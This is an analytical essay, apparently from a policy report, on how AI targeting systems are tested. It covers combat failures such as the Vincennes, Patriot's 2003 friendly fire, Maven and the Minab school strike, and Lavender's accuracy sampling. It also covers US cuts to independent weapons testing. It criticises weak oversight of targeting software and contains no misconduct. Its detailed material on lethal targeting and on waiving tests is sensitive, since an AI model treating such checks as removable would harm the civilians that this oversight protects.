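Whether fielding a weapon early saves lives can depend on how long its faults go unnoticed. Suppose an army can field a weapon now or test it for six months first. A sound weapon saves ten soldiers a month, so fielding it early saves 60. But there is a 30% chance of a fault that the test would have caught, in which case the weapon saves nobody and wrongly kills 20 people a month until someone notices. The expected gain from fielding early is 0.7 × 60, or 42 lives. The expected loss is 0.3 × 20, or six lives, for each month the fault goes unnoticed. Fielding early therefore saves lives on balance if someone notices the fault within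 seven months. If nobody notices for 21 months, as with the last of the Mark 14's faults, the expected loss is 126 lives, three times the expected gain.

These numbers are invented, and they give equal weight to a soldier saved and a civilian killed, which many people would reject. But they show why the MRAP is a poor precedent for AI targeting on land. The Pentagon could risk being wrong about the MRAP because its crews would soon discover the mistake.

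The MRAP program suggests which test to keep when time is short. The department kept the blast test because it checked the one thing the vehicle had to do. For a weapon that chooses targets on land, the nearest equivalent is a test of how often it misidentifies civilian vehicles in pictures not used to train it, backed by some live trials. Collecting the pictures takes the most time, but an army can start while engineers are still building the weapon.

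## What combat use has shown

The best-documented combat failures of software that classifies targets come from automated air defence. A munition may destroy the wrong vehicle on land without anyone being in a position to notice, but when an air-defence crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, somebody soon knows which aircraft is missing, and investigators can compare the crew's records with what was in the sky.

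### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air defence system at sea, which combined radar, computers and missiles. As Cox (2018) recounts in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, the ship's radar showed the Airbus climbing and sending only a civilian identification code. Officers in the combat centre, however, believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

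The confusion began with the transponder, a device that sends a code in response to radar signals. An operator on the *Vincennes* picked up a military code, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and assigned it to the airliner taking off from the same airport. The officer coordinating air defence accepted this because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both military and civilian codes. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was 27 minutes late.

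Aegis, which gave each aircraft a track number, then caused another error by reusing one. Captain William Rogers asked for an update on 4474, the number he had for the approaching aircraft. By then the computer had matched the airliner with a track from the frigate *Sides*, adopted that ship's number for it, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the jet, but he had asked about the airliner.

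Early accounts of the Navy's investigation blamed the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* relayed reports that the radar had worked well and that the stress of a first battle had caused the mistake. Operators did attach the wrong code, misread the schedule and pass on reports without checking them. But the design was also at fault. The computer reassigned the number as its engineers intended, and nothing alerted an officer who was still using the old one. The displays also didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, so people had to work it out from successive altitude readings.

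The captain of the *Sides* had a less capable radar but correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, because it was climbing steadily, emitted no signals typical of an F-14 and did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. He kept his judgment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* better information.

Cox mentions no earlier test that exposed the numbering problem. To produce it, testers would have needed two ships tracking one aircraft, a second aircraft assigned the old number, and an officer who kept using that number under fire. A trial of how many targets Aegis could hit would have included none of these conditions. The Secretary of Defense approved the findings and withdrew an administrative censure, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

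### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft, misclassified aircraft in tests years before the fault killed anyone. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down a British Tornado after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, notes that American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the campaign, so these two attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18% of the total.

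The same record looks far better when errors are counted per sortie. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. Two wrongful shots in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report. But nearly one engagement in five was still a mistake, because enemy missiles were so rare. Testers would have needed about 61,000 independent flights past Patriot batteries without an error to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, more than the whole war provided.

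A series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot's automatic engagement logic misclassified aircraft. Hawley found that engineers did not fully correct this in later software, and that the information never reached operator training or battle procedures. The Defense Science Board reported a similar history for the electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

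A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado concluded that the aircraft's own identification equipment had probably failed. It also criticised Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles as too broad, so the software could misidentify an aircraft even when it applied them correctly. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that in the F/A-18 case, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order a shot. The battery was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

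The operators had mostly done what the army taught them. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft. Automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced only a few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

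The deepest fault was how the army divided the work between people and software. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, with little attention to whether a crew could do it. The army assumed that operators would compensate for the known classification errors but never tested this. An army that relies on officers to catch targeting software's mistakes makes the same assumption, which it can test by planting errors and seeing whether the officers catch them.

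The army rewrote the Patriot software and tested it again in 2006. Hawley's team still saw far too many friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 in that test. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than standard training prepared them for, but the request to release it contained the usual assurances that all was well. Hawley also searched two decades of Patriot's human-factors records and found no mention of the *Vincennes*, although specialists elsewhere had discussed the case widely.

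### Project Maven before the Iran war

Much less is publicly known about software that finds targets on the ground. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. Palantir, an American data company, built the platform, which shows imagery and other intelligence on one screen and lets officers plan strikes there.

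In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes this as the first public statement linking such software to individual American strikes. Iraq's government said that the strikes hit civilian sites. The technology officer did not say which targets the software had helped to identify, so outsiders could not link it to any particular strike, good or bad.

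Military Times reported that Maven's imagery software was 60% accurate that year, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg had reported in early 2024 that the comparison measured how often the software and soldiers of an army corps correctly identified a tank. These figures are now out of date and cover only recognizing objects in images, whereas by 2026 Maven was helping to choose buildings from intelligence records.

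### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials also credited Maven with helping to choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

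Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) summarises an interview in which Palantir's chief technology officer presented the war as the first large combat operation really driven by AI. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but nobody seriously disputes the scale. These figures all measure output, and the department does not appear to have published how many of the first 1,000 targets were correct, how many of them officers rejected, or how long officers spent on each.

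On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported 182. The school, which had its own website by 2026, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval site and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016.

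No published official investigation has attributed this strike to AI or ruled AI out. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, CNN reported (carried by KEYT). Legislators demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October. Yet an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

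Leaks about the strike on an Iranian school mostly point to old data as the cause. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that the preliminary findings were likely to attribute the strike to outdated targeting information, and that officials considered AI an unlikely cause. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the strike's planners because their systems were not connected. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Analysts can compare old and new satellite pictures before a strike, but it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison in this case.

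Other reports describe a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision, but this was an informed guess. A UN mission cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

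These accounts are compatible. A database entry can be years out of date, software can rank the site highly because of that entry, and an officer can approve it for the same reason. In that sequence, the software would have passed on an old human error rather than mistaken a picture of a school for a picture of a barracks, and a perfect image classifier might have made no difference. Woodcock and Dorsey consider it too narrow to ask only whether an AI system misidentified the school, and they are right where test design is concerned. It is still unknown whether the pace of the first day left reviewers too little time to catch the error.

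Testers could have looked for this weakness without a war or live weapons. They could find 59 sites that have changed from military to civilian use, leave the old entries in the database, and count how many reach the strike list. If the software and its reviewers together stopped all 59, the test would show with 95% confidence that the combined process stops at least 95% of such errors.

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, but it still cannot correct the official databases by itself. The summary gives no test results, so it does not show how many outdated entries the revised system would catch. In September, witnesses warned Congress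 that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Lavender and the 90% figure

Israel reportedly checked the accuracy of a targeting system called Lavender by sampling. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using evidence such as their phone contacts. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

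About two weeks into the war, by this account, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

A random sample was a sound method, and several hundred names were enough for a rough estimate. If the checkers confirmed 270 out of 300, the true share for that list would very probably lie between 86% and 93%. But the figure measured only the share of people labelled as affiliated with Hamas who actually were. It did not establish whether a person was a fighter whom the law allows an army to attack, whether he was at the address, or who else lived there. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's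 name or had acquired his old phone.

The checkers also could not compare the labels with answers known to be correct. If they used the same phone records as Lavender, they could agree with it and be wrong for the same reason. A proper check would have needed evidence that Lavender had not used.

Even at face value, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people means 3,700 people misidentified. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so that is roughly 1 in 600. This rate is not far from the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the plan for the imaginary munition, but it makes the software look better than it is because the population includes children, whom nobody would expect it to mark. Among adult men the rate would be several times higher.

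The 90% figure also applied only to the list that the staff had sampled. Officers told Abraham that the number of people marked depended on where commanders set the threshold, and that commanders lowered it when they wanted more targets. Suppose the first 20,000 names were 90% correct, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names that were 60% correct. The whole list would then be about 76% correct, and the 90% figure would no longer describe the system in use.

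Human approval could have removed some of the errors, but the officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that rate, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch women whom the software had marked by mistake but almost none of the wrongly marked men, and experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that a hurried officer would notice anything else.

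The Israeli army rejected this description, telling *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army disputed how officers used the software more than how accurate it was. Israel has not published the sample or the rules for checking it, so outsiders cannot settle either question.

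### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

In Ukraine, as with the Switchblade, the software usually takes over after a person has chosen the target. The pilot of a small explosive drone marks a vehicle on the screen, often when the drone is still several hundred metres away, and the software then steers the drone towards that part of the image. The software has to track the object but not identify it, so its task is much easier than that of Lavender or a munition that searches for tanks.

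The reported benefits are large but uncertain. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. In 2024, an official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters that most units flying by hand hit 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, and predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80%. Depending on which starting rate is right, the software multiplies hits by anywhere from less than two to eight.

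Neither comparison came from a controlled trial. Better units may receive the drones with the software, and commanders may save those drones for clear targets. A brigade could settle much of this by randomly assigning the software to drones and comparing the two groups' hit rates. It could also include drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. If those did as well as the drones with the software, the software's benefit would come from surviving the loss of the radio link rather than from recognising targets better.

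A hit also does not prove that the target was correct. If the pilot marks a civilian van, good guidance makes the mistake more deadly. A Ukrainian drone developer told *Military Times* that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had attacked on a small scale without an operator choosing each target, but it published no error rate.

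Ukrainian units do much of their testing at the front. Workshops near the fighting alter radios, cameras and software, and crews send developers video of drones that missed. If a drone loses its target against snow, the developer can adjust the model and send a new version, sometimes within days. Brave1 has offered foreign companies a similar service since 2025. A company sends its equipment and trains the crews online, and Ukrainian forces test the equipment and report back.

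This cycle lets units learn quickly whether an update raises their hit rate, but a rare tendency to lock on to the wrong vehicle could survive many updates unnoticed. If a unit flies 20 drones a day and receives new software every two weeks, each version makes 280 flights, enough to measure a hit rate of 75% to within about five percentage points. But 280 flights without a wrongful attack would show only that such attacks happen less than about once in 90 flights, and the count would start again with the next version.

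Ukraine has better combat records than most countries at war. A non-profit system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of drone video by late 2024, according to Reuters. Under a government scheme, units also upload video of successful strikes and, once officials confirm the strikes, earn points to spend on more drones. Crews have no reason to submit video of an attack on the wrong car. A dataset built from the submitted videos would help train a model to recognise Russian vehicles, but it would be nearly useless for measuring how often the model misidentifies civilian ones.

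### What combat records leave out

Patriot's missile intercepts produced good combat data. Other sensors had observed eight of the nine well enough for the Defense Science Board to count them as successes, and it called the ninth only probable. Other sensors seldom observe strikes on buildings and people this well. The attacker may never learn who was inside a building, and may record everyone killed as an enemy because the intelligence had identified the place as an enemy position.

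The New York Times obtained the American military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East since 2014. The military accepted only 216 of the reports as credible. In one strike, an object the attackers had seen on video turned out to be a child. For a study published in 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Most of these strikes did not use AI, so they are evidence about how armies keep records, regardless of how targets are chosen.

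Undercounting on that scale would ruin any attempt to certify software from its war record. If someone counted the Minab school as the only wrongful strike among the 13,000 of the Iran campaign, the rule for tests that allow one failure would put the error rate below about 1 in 2,700, well within the imaginary munition's limit. But if the military had confirmed only one of every 31 errors, the true rate would be nearer 1 in 420, and software that should fail would pass because no one had looked for the other errors.

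The United States has fewer people working on civilian harm than it did. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon adopted a strategy for studying and reducing civilian harm in 2022 and ended the programme in 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, went from ten staff working on civilian harm to one. At one strike a day, one person would need more than 35 years to investigate 13,000 strikes.

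To calculate the software's error rate, analysts would need more than a full count of wrongful strikes. They would also need to know how many of the strikes began with its recommendations, how many recommendations officers rejected, and which version produced each one. Any such figures that exist are secret. To calculate the misidentification rate, analysts would need to know how many civilian sites the software examined and correctly passed over, which a list of strikes does not show. Maven has undergone dozens of changes since Minab, so the record from February does not describe the current system.

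Combat records are much better at revealing faults. One well-investigated failure can disprove a claim that reviewers always catch outdated entries and supply a new case for the independent test dataset. Combat also shows whether a drone flies through real jamming and whether tired crews can operate it. An authority could reasonably certify a drone's guidance for use against a marked vehicle partly on the basis of Ukrainian video, but that video would not justify letting the drone choose the vehicle.

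### War as a test, and the people who did not agree to it

Many people who build these weapons argue, with some justification, that only war tests them properly. No exercise could reproduce 41,000 sorties around Patriot batteries, and test ranges struggle to keep up with an enemy that changes its jamming every few weeks. A drone that passed every trial in a quiet desert may fail on its first day in eastern Ukraine. Delays in fielding a weapon also lead to deaths, especially when an army is defending its own towns.

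The argument that only war can reveal a system's problems is weaker for the failures that killed the wrong people. Tests and exercises had already exposed Patriot's classification and identification faults, but these were ignored and became fatal in combat. An audit of old database entries could have found errors like the one at Minab.

The lack of consent is the more serious objection. Medical researchers testing a new drug need the patient's consent, an independent review and a rule for stopping if people are harmed. The families in Minab did not consent, stood to gain nothing from a better targeting system, and have not been given the results. A Ukrainian crew trying new guidance software at least shares the aim of the trial and some of its risk, although conscripts have limited choice and civilians near the front have less.

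An army can reply that it is fighting, not experimenting. If it would have lawfully attacked the same place with an older, less accurate weapon, recording how the new one performs does not leave civilians worse off. Without those records, the next group of civilians would face the same faults. This defence works only when the army has finished the tests it could do elsewhere, has good reason to think the new system is safer than the old one, and would have made the attack without the software.

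Armies can also get much of the realism of combat use without the danger. The trial suggested earlier for language-model agents, in which only evaluators see the software's analysis of live intelligence, would work for other targeting software too. Pilots in Ukraine can test whether a drone holds its lock on real vehicles through real jamming while they still fly it themselves. Evaluators can learn from these trials how often the software would have chosen a school as a target, if someone later checks what each building was, but not how officers would react to the recommendations or how an enemy would respond to the attacks.

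## How institutional pressure weakens testing

Testing is of little use unless testers have the time to do it properly and the standing to report bad results. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing in May 2025, and in January 2026 he set deadlines for adopting AI that leave testers a few weeks. Neither decision changed the law on testing, but officials can weaken testing without doing so because they decide how many testers to employ, which programmes those testers watch and which of the department's own rules to waive.

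### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth told DOT&E to "immediately eliminate" all functions that were redundant or not required by law. He left it 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel, with no more than one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the civil service. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, a defence official put the previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians. GAO, however, found that the office had been authorised to employ 126 civilians, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it had filled 106 of those posts. By any of these counts, the order cut the number of civilians by more than 60%.

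Hegseth also gave officials seven days to end the office's contractor support. Much of that support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that also kept the raw test data. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the institute received notice to stop all its work for DOT&E. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to the data for about two months, while the remaining staff were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left.

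According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office sent out six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a government-wide pause on layoffs. By September it had recovered some posts and was back to 45 civilian positions. GAO's figures for five parts of the office show where the posts returned.

| Authorised civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
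|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The cyber unit is almost back to its old size, but the land unit, which would presumably handle an army munition that hunts vehicles, has lost about three-quarters of its posts. Hegseth's reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. That work probably covered AI at least in part, and Military Times does not say who has taken it over.

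The loss of senior posts may matter as much as the number of staff lost. DOT&E's deputy directors used to hold a rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped them when they disagreed with the officers running a programme. The order eliminated those posts, and the office gave the deputies' duties to more junior staff on top of their existing jobs. The current director told GAO that he was trying to turn these roles into proper senior positions, though still below the old rank.

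### Programmes that leave the director's view

DOT&E oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, and its oversight list then fell from 265 programmes to 173 in 2025. Staffing fell by a larger proportion, so the office went from about two programmes for each authorised civilian position before the order to nearly four by January 2026. The "action officers" who assess programmes have more than that each, because not everyone in the office does this work. They told GAO that they had received extra programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare.

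GAO found that programmes left the oversight list because they had finished testing, because the department had cancelled or merged them, or because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Only the last reason suggests that DOT&E may have removed programmes to reduce its workload after the office shrank.

A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) names some of the programmes. They include the army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace part of its Black Hawk helicopter fleet, and several satellite and radar programmes that warn of missile attacks. The army was trying to speed up the aircraft programme before testing was complete, which made schedule-driven mistakes more likely. The programme lost its outside overseer during this period. None of the programmes named in the letter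 is an AI system for choosing targets.

Warren and Norcross also complained that the department told Congress on 5 August that the list had 251 programmes, then two days later posted a list, dated 31 July, with 94 fewer. They suspected that the figure given to Congress was deliberately inaccurate, though it could also have come from an official who had not seen the new list. They cited press reports that the cuts were revenge for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system, but produced no document showing that motive.

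When a programme is dropped from outside oversight, the service's own test agency can still run an operational test, but the programme loses the outside reviewer who can call the test inadequate and report that to Congress. For a targeting system, this could mean that nobody outside the service checks whether the test images resembled the places where troops will use the system.

Other programmes never get on the list because the faster "middle tier" route falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Action officers feared that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO reports the concern but does not identify a programme that did so.

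The same is true of the labels in Directive 3000.09, which determine whether a weapon must go through the senior reviews. No service is publicly known to have chosen a label to escape review, but the department does not publish its classifications, so an outsider would have little chance of finding such a case.

### The annual report, and what officials withhold

The law requires the director to report to Congress each year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, came from Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official whom Hegseth had appointed to run the office during the cuts. It covers individual programmes in each service, from the F-35 to a new army rifle, as well as missile defence and testing resources. Its ten department-wide entries include a healthcare management system and a biological detector, but neither they nor the army entries include Maven, the department's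 best-known targeting software, which American forces were using in Iran when the report came out. Testers may have examined Maven elsewhere, perhaps in a classified document, but the public cannot learn from these entries whether it works.

Quade's introduction does not mention that the office had lost most of its staff. One sentence in the resources chapter, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, promises a study to find gaps in expertise in the department's test workforce after "recent T&E workforce reductions". The chapter also says testers need skills in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It asks for a credible synthetic range where testers can run autonomous systems' hardware and software in realistic conditions. DOT&E made these requests two months after Hegseth told the department to adopt new AI models within weeks.

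In the introduction, Quade also proposes to reduce, "if not eliminate", the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to draw on data from early versions of software that troops are already using. There is a good argument for this, since ignoring 5,000 sound trials by a contractor would be wasteful. But the contractor chose the conditions and may have chosen which runs to report, and Congress created the office because it distrusted results from people with a stake in them. Pooled data would be as good as separate operational data only if testers could see every run, including the failures, and confirm that ordinary troops would get similar results.

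All the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July 2026, according to a second letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The law requires the director to include an unclassified version with any classified or restricted report sent to Congress. Their absence from the website does not prove that the department broke this rule, as Congress may still have its copies. The removal mainly affects people outside Congress, including engineers who could learn from faults in other companies' systems. The tendency to withhold information began before Hegseth. The letter cites a December 2021 Breaking Defense article about the office's plans to restrict what it published on weapons programmes.

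Congress gave DOT&E 60 days from the passage of the 2026 appropriations act to explain how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not delivered the explanation by May. In the defence act for that year, Congress also told the Secretary of Defense to ensure that each budget request for DOT&E is sufficient for its legal duties. The Secretary, who made the cuts, still draws up the request and so has the first say on what is sufficient.

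### Thirty days to adopt a new model

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put similar pressure on AI testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, describes the strategy as emphasising a wartime footing and calling for an "AI first" force. The strategy set new timelines for development and told the department to measure how new AI affects missions. Kane and Chaudhry explain that it also required the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release, and left the method to later guidance.

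Whether 30 days is enough depends on what testers have ready on the first day. A computer can run thousands of stored problems overnight. Suppose testers run a new language model ten times on each of 300 problems to learn how well it recommends targets. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, judging all 3,000 takes 500 hours, or about three weeks for four experts working full time. The team could meet the deadline if it already had the problems and the right answers. It would not also have time to watch officers use the model for long enough to learn how often they catch its mistakes.

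Testers also have to repeat the work for each new model. On 1 May 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, the department expanded access to its most secret networks from one company's frontier models to those of eight. If each company released four models a year, testers would have 32 to evaluate, and on average two or three would be within their 30 days at any time. Kane and Chaudhry found that the department had not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

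A short deadline, like the one President Bush set for missile defence, tempts officials to call a system ready because the date has arrived. No one has shown that the 30-day rule has put an unsafe model into use. A careful official could satisfy the rule by deploying a new model to summarise documents and keeping it out of targeting decisions until there was enough evidence to support that use. But the official will find this delay harder to explain if the model is more impressive.

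### The Barrier Removal Board

The January strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any testing, contracting or hiring requirement not set by statute. The law still requires an operational test for major programmes and the director's report before full production. But most of the rules written specifically for AI come only from department policy, including those on the independent test dataset, the tests of a model inside the complete system and the reviews of autonomous weapons. On a plain reading, the board could waive any of these three, although nothing public shows how its power fits with the directive's own waiver clause.

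There appears to be no public list of the board's waivers, and the board may have dropped only redundant paperwork. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the department's lack of preparation, but they think the removal of barriers over the previous 18 months was "long overdue". Still, a board whose name and purpose are to remove barriers is a poor judge of which barriers protect people. If a programme asks to skip the independent test dataset because collecting pictures would take four months, the board knows how much time the waiver would save, but not whether the drone would misidentify tractors, because only the test would reveal that.

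Publishing a waiver would put little burden on the department. The department could state the rule being waived, the reason and the date the exemption ends, and leave out the weapon's secret details.

### Demonstrations and tests

The department wanted first demonstrations of its priority AI projects by July 2026. It missed that deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. Someone may have refused to demonstrate software that was not ready, which would be to the department's credit, but the projects may equally be in trouble.

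A demonstration can show that a system can do something, but its sponsor usually picks the conditions and nobody has to count the failures. A drone that recognises vehicles correctly 80% of the time will identify all three vehicles in a three-vehicle demonstration about half the time. Senior visitors will remember the success, and a later decision paper may call the event a test.

Missile defence is the closest to a documented case of institutional pressure weakening testing, because the scripted intercepts by prototypes showed that a hit was possible but very little about the version deployed in silos. Some participants in the Replicator boat demonstration called it a success despite the misidentifications, which is hard to dispute unless someone has set a threshold for success beforehand.

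### Speed and assurance in the June memorandum

In his June 2026 memorandum, President Trump tried to combine speed with safety. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", repeats the one-month target for new models and makes assurance one of its four pillars. Assurance here means ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and complies with law and policy. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum assigns no office or money to this work.

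The criticism is mostly fair, though the memorandum did order standard test methods for national-security AI by early October. A standard method would save each programme from inventing its own and make it harder for managers to choose an easy one. But officials still have to apply the method while meeting a deployment deadline. Everyone can check whether they met the deadline, but nobody has set a numerical standard for adequate assurance, so most officials will put the deadline first when the two conflict.

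Kane and Chaudhry also argue that skipping evaluation would slow adoption, which should concern supporters of speed. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, its users will discover the failures themselves, lose trust in it and work around it. This is plausible, though automation bias suggests that some users would trust the model too much.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for trustworthy AI. Until August 2025, its head reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The department then moved the office under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose negotiators were pressing Anthropic that autumn to drop its restrictions. The new arrangement resembles the one Congress rejected for weapons in 1983, in which the people who checked a product worked for an official who wanted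 it delivered.

The office has a Responsible AI Division, whose job includes assessment, testing and monitoring, as well as "streamlining" the rules. The department authorised ten posts for the division in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three and thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO linked the gap to competing work, including a set of generative AI tools. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, so his policies cannot explain the whole decline.

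GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. A 2021 department memo had set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and monitoring.

| GAO's question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six had, four had not |
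| Did the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four reported that they did not |
| Would anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the four projects' requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets. EconoTimes goes further, reporting that none of the requirements matched the tenets. Testers check a system against its requirements, so a targeting model whose requirements omit monitoring can pass every test without any means of monitoring it.

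The six offices that identified risks may well be the more careful ones. Any AI that finds targets carries some operational risk, so an office that has found none has probably not looked hard, unless its project is at a very early stage or does something harmless. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are a clearer cause for concern, because plans for retraining and withdrawal depend on noticing when a deployed model gets worse.

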